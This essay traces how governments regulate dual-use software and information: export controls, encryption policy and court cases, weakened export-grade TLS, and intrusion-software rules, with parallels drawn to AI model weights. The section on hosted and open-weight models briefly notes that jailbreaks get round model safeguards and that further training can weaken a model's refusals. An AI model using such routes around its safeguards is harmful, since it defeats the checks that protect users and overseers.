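# How governments have regulated dual-use software and information, and what carries over to AI models

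## How law can reach software and information

Dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses; export lawyers use the term more narrowly, for items with both civilian and military uses. When an exporter ships a machine tool precise enough to cut parts for a uranium centrifuge, a customs officer can open the crate, check the machine against its papers and hold it until the exporter produces a licence. But the exporter can send the design file for the same parts by email, and if someone then posts it on a public website, any number of people can copy it without going through customs. Governments have tried to control such files through export licensing, copyright, criminal law and financial regulation. Encryption software is the best-known precedent, and since 2025 US officials have applied some of the same legal tools to AI models.

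Intangible technology usually means software, data, designs or know-how that one person can transfer to another without moving a physical object. *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US law does not distinguish between tangible and intangible transfers of controlled technology. Emailing a design can therefore require the same licence as shipping a machine. Enforcement differs, because an email passes no point where an officer could inspect it.

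### Why files are harder to control than goods

Anyone who receives a file can make more copies at almost no cost, so a rule that binds only the original supplier does not restrict later ones. The maker of a machine tool, by contrast, has to build each unit, so a regulator can watch one factory and count what it produces.

Public release is also practically irreversible. A company that sends a design to one customer under contract can still demand its return, inspect the customer's systems and sue. Once the company has posted the design on an open website, nobody has a list of the people who hold it. A court can order the publisher to take the page down and fine it, but that doesn't remove the copies other people already have. Some programs become less useful as the systems around them change, but regulators don't control how quickly this happens. A government that wants to keep a file out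 of the wrong hands therefore has to act before publication. For material that counts as expression, this means a prior restraint, which is an order or licence requirement that stops the expression before publication.

The effect of software depends heavily on who runs it. An owner can use a program that searches code for security flaws to patch them, and an intruder can use the same program to break in. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly says that the basic algorithms of machine learning have so many applications that existing controls would mostly not cover them, even where a finished model built with them is covered. It expects that extending controls to every widely applicable model or data set would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

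The transfer and use of software and information also leave little trace. SIPRI expects enforcement to depend on special investigations, such as audits with digital forensics, because licensing authorities seldom see intangible transfers. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

### Five places where a rule can attach

A lawmaker who wants to prevent harm from a piece of software can fasten a rule to any of five things.

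- The artefact itself. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, a section of the US export rules in the online federal code, certain files ready to load into a 3D printer to make a firearm stay under control even after someone has posted them online.
- Its transfer. A researcher who emails listed software from Helsinki to a colleague in Seoul is an exporter under the EU regulation, as the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes clear.
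- The maker's purpose. Software that no list describes in its own right can still need a licence because someone specially designed or modified it for a listed machine.
- The operator's conduct. Someone in the United States who puts certain encryption programs online for download has to check whether requests from most foreign countries come from a government address.
- The end use. An exporter who knows that an ordinary, unlisted program will help build a missile needs a licence to send it.

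A law can regulate the software or information itself, its end use, its transfer or its operator, and each kind of rule calls for different evidence. A rule about the artefact is the simplest to apply, since an official need only examine the file, but it also catches security testers who need the tool for legitimate work. A rule about end use avoids that problem but requires prosecutors to prove what somebody knew. SIPRI notes that people who prepare training data for an AI system structure and label it with a goal in mind, so the data set can itself be evidence of what they were trying to build. Rules on transfer become less effective as copying gets easier. Rules on operators hold up better, provided there is an operator the regulator can find.

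### How export control works for intangibles

The United States splits export controls between two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use and ordinary commercial items. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List, along with help to foreigners in making or using them. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, extends them to everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made products with enough controlled US content. Items that fall exclusively under the ITAR are not subject to the EAR.

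The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states that maintain common lists of conventional arms and dual-use items. It has no enforcement arm, so each member applies the lists through its own law. Its *About Us* page gives the aim as "promoting transparency and greater responsibility" in transfers. Its members include the United States, Russia and nearly all EU states, but not China. Decisions need consensus, so any member can block a new control. CSIS describes the arrangement as built for the hardware age, because at first it covered mainly software that accompanied a controlled machine. Later additions include software for intruding into computer networks and for designing chips.

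The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, is binding law across the Union. Its Annex I follows internationally agreed controls and covers items from nuclear materials to computers, telecommunications and information security. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* amended the list in September 2025. Member states can also ban or require licences for unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights.

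All of these systems start from a control list, a government's list of items whose export may need a licence. The list defines items by technical specifications. The American one, the Commerce Control List, has over 3,000 entries by CSIS's count. An exporter first checks whether the regulations apply to the item and then whether the list describes it. Whether the exporter must apply for a licence depends on the destination, recipient and use. A licence is government permission for a given export or set of exports, but EU authorities can also issue broader permissions, including general authorisations that let listed items go to close partners such as Japan or the United Kingdom.

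Control lists cover two kinds of intangibles, software and technology. Software is controlled if a list describes it by technical parameters or if it meets the "specially designed or modified" test. Wassenaar defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. It can take the form of blueprints, formulae, manuals or personal assistance. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" to reach the performance that puts the product on the list, which excludes much general engineering knowledge. Both tests leave room for judgement, and SIPRI finds that some states apply them more strictly than others.

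Unlisted items can still need a licence under a catch-all control, which depends on the end use or end user. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the American version requires a licence to export any item subject to the EAR if the exporter has "knowledge" that it will help someone make or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and exporters can't avoid the rule by deliberately not finding out. BIS can also give a company this knowledge by sending it an "is informed" letter, which says that a transaction could involve a prohibited use. The company needs a licence from that moment, with no public rulemaking beforehand.

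When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person there, US law treats the release as an export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the United States. This is called a deemed export. Letting a visiting engineer read the code on a screen or explaining it aloud is enough, but handing over object code, the machine-readable version, is not. The EAR consider only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Under the ITAR, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains to its researchers, the release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence.

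The rules on storage also focus on who can read the data. Under BIS's Part 734, sending unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and the company does not deliberately store it in one of a group of restricted countries. Knowingly giving an unauthorised person the password needs the same permission as giving that person the technology.

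Most unclassified technology and software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. Basic research that scientists ordinarily share has a similar exemption. Publishing a file therefore usually ends the government's power to license its export, and also makes the file impossible to recall. Officials made exceptions where they found this unacceptable. Besides the firearm files, encryption software in electronic form stays under the EAR after publication unless the publisher meets further conditions, although a printed book containing the same source code is not covered.

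### Model weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A trained AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training, the developer's software runs the model on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this many times to reduce the errors. The resulting weights hold what the model has learned and are stored in an ordinary file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training, which is the expensive part.

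Developers release models in two main ways. With a hosted model, users send requests over the internet to the provider's servers, which run the model and return answers, and the weights stay on those servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

The provider of a hosted model keeps considerable control after launch because every request passes through its machines. It can monitor how the model is used. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), by the US company Anthropic, says the company keeps customer data from that model for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. A provider can also filter requests. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* describes how Anthropic's system passes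 risky requests on cybersecurity or biology to a less capable model. Finally, a provider can suspend a single customer or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two models within hours of a US export-control order in June 2026.

These powers have limits. Anthropic concedes in the same statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreaks and that someone will probably find broader ones eventually. The withdrawal was also much broader than the order, which covered only foreign nationals. The law firm Mayer Brown reports in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that the company said it could not technically separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so Americans lost access too.

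The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page, publish a corrected version and stop supporting the old one, but it cannot see how people use their copies. Filters on the developer's servers do not apply to those copies, and users can weaken the model's built-in refusals by training it further. Other companies often host open-weight models and can monitor and filter their customers' use, but a customer who objects can download the weights instead. The developer of a hosted model can lose control in the same way if someone steals the weights and posts them.

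A hosted model has more in common with a machine in a guarded building than with a file on a website. Its weights do not spread, its provider can end access, and its use leaves records, though whether a use is harmful still depends on the user's intentions. The traditional American reading of export law left hosted models out, even though they seem easier to control than downloadable files. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered foreign customers who use a program on a US server without downloading it. BIS reasoned that these customers send in data and get processed data back, so no software is exported, though technology might be. Open-weight models are also largely exempt, because published software generally falls outside the control lists. On that reading, a licence requirement on transfer applies mainly to developers who send unpublished weights abroad,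 and even then SIPRI considers it open to interpretation when the international standards cover a model.

The House of Representatives and BIS have both moved to limit the exemption for remote use. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports. The bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. In November BIS issued a rule narrowing the exemption where foreign data centres rent out computing power, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

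One part of the EAR applies regardless of how the user obtained the model. It forbids "US persons", including companies, from supporting the making or use of weapons of mass destruction anywhere in the world without a licence. CSET stresses that this holds even if all the software is foreign, open source or already published, and argues that the rule raises no problem of prior restraint because it restricts an activity rather than information. The rule does not bind a foreigner abroad who acts for nobody in the United States and works with technology outside US jurisdiction. To enforce it against those it does bind, the government first has to learn of the use. A company that hosts a model may have logs that show the use, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines need not keep any.

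## Encryption software under export control

Encryption software lets any ordinary computer scramble a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until late 1996 the US government listed most encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence under the ITAR, the regulations that also cover tanks and body armour.

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, trace encryption's listing under export controls to the years after the Second World War, when governments and their armed forces were almost the only buyers of encryption equipment. A civilian market appeared in the 1970s. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which grew out of work at IBM, for its own sensitive but unclassified data. In the same decade, academics including Diffie developed public-key cryptography,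 which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the committee suggested only that authors voluntarily submit papers to the NSA. Officials had no power over the research, but exports already needed their permission.

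Munitions status was a heavy burden on commercial software. Approval for a licence took weeks or months. Each licence named the product and the customer, but software companies often sold through resellers and didn't know who the final customers were. For dual-use goods, officials considered whether buyers could get an equivalent product from foreign suppliers. The law on military exports had no such provision, so officials could refuse a licence even if an equivalent was available elsewhere.

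### What the intelligence agencies wanted to protect

The US government restricted encryption exports because, a State Department official said in a court declaration, the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the United States. Judge Fletcher (1999) later quoted the declaration in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*.

Diffie and Landau write that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Encryption itself marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but when many do, even weakly, the recordings fill the interceptor's disks and the sorting fails. The agencies therefore had a reason to keep encryption rare as well as weak.

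Export control also affected Americans, although Congress never restricted the use of encryption at home. A typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, the two had to work together, and foreign customers would know they were getting the inferior product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Diffie and Landau conclude that officials came to value the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for their effect abroad.

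### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for products with short keys (40 bits or less). The products had to use one of two approved algorithms, both of which were the company's trade secrets.

A key of *n* bits can take 2^*n* values, so a 40-bit key is one of about 1.1 trillion. An attacker with no better method can try them all, which takes about 12.7 days at a million guesses a second. On average, the attacker finds the right key halfway through. Each added bit doubles the number of keys and therefore the time.

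| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 1 million guesses a second | Full search at 1 billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12.7 days | 18 minutes |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 25.5 days | 37 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,280 years | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years | 585 years |

Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 needed about a month to break a 40-bit key by trying every possible key, or roughly 400,000 guesses a second. That was too little protection for a company's product plans or personnel records. Yet even 40-bit encryption would have hampered the NSA's sorting of traffic if a few per cent of the world's traffic had used it, so the limit probably satisfied neither companies nor the NSA.

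The limit also stayed fixed while computers got faster, so the products it allowed became easier to break each year. If the number of guesses a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, a search that takes 12.7 days at the start takes about three hours ten years later. At that rate, officials would have had to raise the limit by one bit every 18 months to keep the level of protection constant. The choice of a fixed number came up again in 2025, with the computing threshold for AI models.

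The same thing happened at 56 bits, the key length of DES. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 to find a DES key in 56 hours. The government freed 56-bit products for export that September. By then customers around the world wanted 128 bits, which cost no more to build or run.

Key length was also a weak legal test because a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. Officials had hoped to use key length to separate civilian products from military ones, as they might use the calibre of a gun.

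### PGP and the printed code

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. The program spread over the internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case without explanation.

Diffie and Landau suspect that a book was part of the reason the grand jury investigation of PGP ended without an indictment. MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper, in a typeface that a scanner could easily turn back into a file. The government did not challenge the implied claim that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the book. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a guess because the grand jury gave no reasons.

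In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of fourteen encryption algorithms. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. The department classed the disk as a "defense article" and rejected two appeals, the second in June 1995.

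Karn sued, and in March 1996 he lost. Judge Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decision to put an item on the munitions list. Karn argued that the bar covered only the wording of the list, and that a judge could still decide whether a particular disk fitted it. Richey called this reading strained and feared that every disappointed exporter would sue. He could still hear the constitutional claims, but he rejected them. In his view, the rule was not aimed at the content of what Karn wanted to say, and it met the looser test that courts apply to restrictions of that kind. An appeals court returned the case to the trial court in 1997 because the rules had changed since his ruling.

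The department's distinction between printed and electronic code had some practical basis. Someone with a printed copy has to type or scan the code and correct the errors before it will run, which deters casual users but does little to stop a foreign government or a software company. When officials rewrote the rules in 1996, they kept the exemption for print but reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

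### From the State Department to the rule of January 2000

The Clinton administration tried several ways to keep access to encrypted messages while giving industry more freedom. Its Clipper programme of 1993 offered stronger, 80-bit encryption, but federal agencies would have held copies of the keys. Few people adopted it. In late 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's export rules (the ITAR) to the Commerce Department's (the EAR). Many of the licensing staff moved to Commerce too, so the industry doubted that much would change.

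Under the EAR, encryption was still controlled more strictly than other software. The usual exemptions for published software and for products already available abroad did not apply to it. Posting an encryption program online counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to prevent foreigners from accessing it. For 1997 and 1998, the department let companies export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the keys. The government dropped this condition before the two years were up.

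Outside pressure for looser export controls was growing. In 1996 a National Research Council panel of sixteen experts, thirteen of them with security clearances, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm and recommended relaxing the controls. Members of Congress introduced bills to do so, but none had enough votes to override a veto.

Briefly in 1998, the administration seemed to have saved the policy through diplomacy. The Wassenaar states agreed to free mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied control of anything stronger. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes this as the moment when the Cold War rules looked likely to survive. But Wassenaar leaves enforcement to each member, and news of ECHELON, a US-led interception network that covered commercial satellite links, persuaded European governments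 that their own companies needed strong encryption.

In 1999 one of the bills passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. The executive branch therefore kept the power to tighten them again.

The new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. Key length was no longer a major factor, and how regulators treated a product depended mainly on how the company sold it and to whom.

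- For "retail" products, sold widely and not tailored to the customer, the exporter submitted the product for a single technical review. If it heard nothing within thirty days, it could ship.
- Companies could sell many other products to commercial customers without a licence, but not to foreign governments.
- Anyone could post open source code online after notifying the department.

Products meant to protect communications infrastructure did not qualify as retail. Diffie and Landau point out that national communication systems are the main target of American interception, so the agencies kept control over the exports that mattered most to them. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on exports among its members and to close partners. The United States matched this in July.

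Besides the growth of the internet, Diffie and Landau give two less obvious reasons for the change. Open-source software had no single manufacturer for officials to license, and a programmer abroad could add encryption to an operating system exported from the United States without it. The government, a large software customer, also wanted to buy strong security off the shelf, but companies would not build it into domestic products that they could not export.

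### Bernstein and Junger

Two professors were challenging the rules in court during these years. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce an input to a short output from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Snuffle turned any such function into an encryption system, and Bernstein meant it partly to show that the legal distinction was absurd. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

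The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence for his code, a plain-English version of it and his academic paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper only after he sued. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused to dismiss the case and wrote, "this court finds that source code is speech" (EFF 1996). She compared code to music and mathematical equations, and held that its usefulness to a computer did not change this. In December she ruled that the ITAR licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked procedural safeguards, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. By then Clinton had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Bernstein amended his claim, and in 1997 Patel struck down the new rules as well, but her order was put on hold during the government's appeal.

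In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her judgment by two votes to one. Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code does. Fletcher answered that under this argument, even the slightest "direct functionality" would remove all protection from expression, and ordinary speech could require a license once computers obey spoken commands.

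Fletcher then examined how licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, under no narrower standard. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring the application to the president. An applicant who was refused could not go to court. Fletcher ruled against the government because of these defects, but stressed that the ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and gave no opinion on object code. The panel also did not have to consider whether publishing Snuffle would put the country in immediate danger, because the government had not argued that it would.

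Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but thought that most people want encryption code only for what it does. He would have sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the rules violated Bernstein's own rights, instead of striking them down for everyone.

The majority's ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the full court voted to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place. After the January 2000 rule, the government argued that the dispute was moot, and the Supreme Court never considered the case.

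Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were controlled. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. The trial court ruled against him, holding that encryption code is inherently functional.

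The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He wrote that courts should consider a program's function afterward, when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it directly and materially. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found that the record did not settle whether it did in this case. He sent the case back for review under the new rules.

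*Junger* set an appellate precedent that source code is protected speech. The argument in *Bernstein* is detailed but has no binding force. Neither case settled whether a better-designed licensing system for encryption code would be constitutional, and courts considered the status of code again in later disputes.

### What is still controlled

The Commerce Control List still defines controlled encryption by key length. It covers products whose main encryption uses keys of more than 56 bits, or more than 512 bits for common public-key methods. Almost every encryption product now on sale meets this definition, so the exceptions largely determine which products are restricted.

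Mass-market products, such as phones and ordinary consumer software, move to a less restrictive entry on the control list and can go to most countries without a licence. Many other products qualify for Licence Exception ENC. Exporters self-classify ordinary items and send the government a yearly report. For more sensitive items, including network infrastructure equipment and source code that is not public, they must submit technical details and wait 30 days. Sales of some of these items to government customers outside a list of friendly countries still need a licence. The exception does not cover exports to sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea.

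Published source code that uses standard cryptography is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since 2021, the publisher has had to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard. Diffie and Landau had objected to the original, broader notice requirement as a possible prior restraint. They also questioned its purpose, since the agencies presumably monitor the web anyway.

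### The damage from export-grade encryption

Companies had built the weak versions into software that lasted much longer than the rule. Web browsers and sites encrypt their connections with a protocol called SSL, later renamed TLS. To make products exportable, engineers added "export" options to the protocol, with 40-bit keys for the data and 512-bit RSA keys for setting up the connection. RSA is a public-key method that an attacker can break by factoring a large number, so a 512-bit RSA key offers much less protection than a 512-bit key that the attacker would have to guess. According to Bernstein's post *The sins of the 90s* (2024) on the cr.yp.to blog, 95% of SSL connections in the late 1990s were limited to RSA keys of this size.

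After 2000 nobody needed the export options for legal reasons, but many servers kept accepting them so that old browsers would work. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks that exploited these options.

In the FREAK attack, disclosed in March 2015, an attacker who could alter traffic between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had never requested it. The attacker could then factor the key within hours, for about $100 of rented computing, and read the connection. Scans by a University of Michigan team found that 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when the flaw became public.

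Logjam, which David Adrian and colleagues published two months later, did the same to Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number, so an attacker could spend a week on calculations for that number and then break each connection in about a minute.

DROWN, an attack published by Nimrod Aviram and colleagues in 2016, worked even against connections that used only modern encryption. If a server also accepted the obsolete second version of SSL with its 40-bit export options, an attacker could send it test messages in the old protocol and use the replies to decrypt recorded modern connections that relied on the same RSA key. The team did this in under eight hours for $440 and found that 33% of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable.

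These percentages measure exposure, not how many connections anyone broke. Export law was only one cause of that exposure. Protocol designers had left openings for an attacker to force a weaker option, and server operators had fifteen years to switch the old modes off. But the 512-bit and 40-bit options existed because of the export limits, and those options put American websites at risk along with foreign ones.

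### Did the controls fail?

Many accounts say that export controls on encryption failed. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that the controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judge that they succeeded for forty of their fifty years.

By the mid-1990s, export controls could not keep strong encryption from foreigners who looked for it. PGP was on the internet, and anyone with patience could type in the code from Schneier's book. If the aim was to deny encryption to capable adversaries, the policy had failed well before the government gave it up.

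The controls worked much better on ordinary users, who use whatever encryption comes with their software. The most direct evidence is the 95% figure for SSL, which is somewhat more credible because an opponent of the controls cited it to make a different point. A few American companies supplied most of the world's software, so officials could influence nearly everyone's default encryption by licensing those companies. Even buyers in Denmark, which had no controls of its own, often got the weakened American product.

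It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Diffie and Landau also blame the difficulty of adding security to existing systems and the high initial cost of security, which brings little benefit until nearly everyone has paid for it. They concede that US companies would have built separate domestic versions if customers had wanted security enough. Events after 2000 support this. Bernstein cites reports that connections to Facebook were still unencrypted in 2010, when the site had half a billion users and the export rules had been loose for ten years. The controls probably delayed strong encryption by several years in products that already had some encryption, such as browsers. There is much less reason to think they caused the general lack of encryption elsewhere.

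As Bernstein argues, export controls limited how secure online shopping was but did not stop its growth. Opponents of the controls in Congress had warned of devastating effects on the electronic economy, but Amazon's revenue rose from under $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while most connections still used weak keys.

What the agencies gained from the delay is mostly secret, but Bernstein quotes one indication from a 2010 presentation by GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. According to the presentation, the NSA had spent a decade trying to break common internet encryption, and "vast amounts" of previously discarded encrypted data were now exploitable. If the spread of strong encryption forced the agencies to discard data for years, then each year of delay before 2000 probably benefited them.

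## Intrusion software and commercial spyware

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states extended export controls to software for breaking into computers and phones. France and Britain proposed the change, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. Non-governmental organisations had warned that repressive governments were using such products to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters.

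The states added two groups of items to the dual-use list. One covers systems that tap a country's main internet lines, search the traffic for personal details such as email addresses, and map who is in touch with whom. A product must do all three to be covered. This group caused little argument. The other group concerns "intrusion software", and the United States took more than eight years to put it into force.

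### What the 2013 text covered

Ruohonen and Kimppa quote a definition of intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's defences. The software must also extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which programmers use to study how software works.

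Ruohonen and Kimppa think this definition would cover much of the security industry, including automatic vulnerability scanners. Their reading gives too little weight to the opening condition, since an ordinary scanner neither hides from antivirus software nor defeats a device's defences. But tools that imitate real attackers may do both, and the definition makes no exception for tools used with the machine owner's consent.

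As Just Security explained, the states listed software specially built to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. A presentation by the Wassenaar Arrangement gives two reasons for leaving it out. Each piece of intrusion software is different, and carrying any infected device abroad could have been an export violation, even for someone who unknowingly took an infected laptop on a business trip.

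The effect of this drafting is easiest to see with three items.

- **A spyware console.** A police or intelligence officer uses the console to choose a phone, send the spyware and read what comes back. Its maker designed it to deliver and operate intrusion software, so the 2013 text covers it. The program that ends up on the target's phone is not on the list.
- **A penetration-testing product.** Companies hire testers to attack their own networks and find the weak points. The product launches the attacks and controls the machines that the testers get into. Technically it does the same job as the console, so the text covers it too.
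- **A vulnerability report sent abroad.** A researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's program. She emails the company a description, an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and an explanation of how the exploit gets past the program's defences. The description and the exploit are unlisted. The explanation may be listed, because the states also added technology required to develop intrusion software.

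In the third case, the researcher might have needed a licence to warn the only company that could fix the flaw. The states had kept malicious code off the list but had included the knowledge of how to write it, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

### The American proposal of 2015

On 20 May 2015, BIS published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, that would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada. The draft named penetration-testing products and counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as listed technology. Officials would normally have refused licences for anything that had or supported a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) or a zero-day exploit (one that uses a flaw the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix). Applicants would also have had to give BIS the relevant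 source code on request.

BIS pointed out that its encryption rules already covered most of these products, and it planned to issue broad licences. But the products would have lost the encryption exception (ENC). BIS also conceded that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and it asked companies how many more licences they would need, including for deemed exports to foreign staff.

The draft received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters thought the entries covered more than the drafters had intended and would burden legitimate business. Many also warned that the control on technology could cripple security research. Ruohonen and Kimppa report that Google called the rules dangerously broad and vague, and feared the licensing costs for companies that run campaigns to find flaws in their own products. Synack,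 FireEye and other security companies formed a coalition against the draft.

Ruohonen and Kimppa also describe a split among campaigners, in which the EFF sided with the industry while human rights groups that had pressed for the 2013 change wanted export controls on offensive tools. The joint comments that EFF (2015) and other civil society groups filed in July suggest a narrower disagreement. These groups accepted the rule's aim and presented evidence that repressive governments were abusing imported surveillance products. They objected to how the rule was drafted and recommended ways to tailor it so that it would spare research and testing tools.

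### Exemptions for defenders

BIS dropped the draft, and American negotiators returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017. They wanted to remove the concept of intrusion software, according to Ruohonen and Kimppa, but it stayed. In December 2017 the Wassenaar states published three changes.

- The list now refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, where it had referred more loosely to operating it or communicating with it.
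- The control on technology no longer applies to information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or to respond to a cyber incident.
- Products that only provide basic software updates are exempt.

The exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers reports to people responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair, if the purpose is to resolve it. The researcher in Texas can therefore send the German company her full explanation without a licence, but she could not use the exemption to sell it to a foreign broker who deals in exploits. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that exploits themselves are still not on the control list, although the separate rules on weapons may cover military ones.

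BIS issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022 after a delay (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022). The rule lists the products but adds a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send them to most countries without applying for a licence. ACE has four main limits.

- It does not cover a small group of embargoed countries.
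- It excludes government customers in countries that the United States treats as security or proliferation risks, even when they want the tools for defence. Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan get some relief from this.
- It excludes most private customers in a smaller group of countries, which includes China and Russia. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies can still receive the tools there, and so can people who need them for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
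- It excludes any export if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator.

The last limit separates spyware consoles from penetration-testing products. Spyware is made to enter phones without their owners' permission, so a vendor could hardly use ACE even to sell to a friendly government. Penetration testers have permission, so they can use ACE for most clients. Many of their products contain strong encryption and remain under the encryption entries and ENC.

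Even so, a defender can need a licence for fairly ordinary work. One of the 34 FAQs BIS answered to explain the rule concerns a security specialist who trains a corporate partner's staff in one of the restricted countries. ACE covers the staff, but if a few local officials also attend, the specialist needs a licence before showing them the controlled tools.

The FAQs also apply BIS's 2014 view of cloud software to attack tools. A tester who runs the software from a server in the United States exports nothing, but copying it to a foreign client's network before running it could require a licence. Published tools are exempt, like most published software. Export law therefore covers the spread of unpublished copies, while criminal hacking law covers attacks launched from American servers.

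The country limits can also change for diplomatic reasons. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a group of close partners, which made ACE available for exports there, as the National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reports. BIS cited the country's status as a major defence partner and its promises to protect American technology. The condition about unauthorised use still applies.

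### The EU's catch-all

The EU adopted many of the Wassenaar cyber controls before the United States did, according to CSIS. In 2021 it went further with a new dual-use regulation, 2021/821, which includes a catch-all for cyber-surveillance items. These are products specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems.

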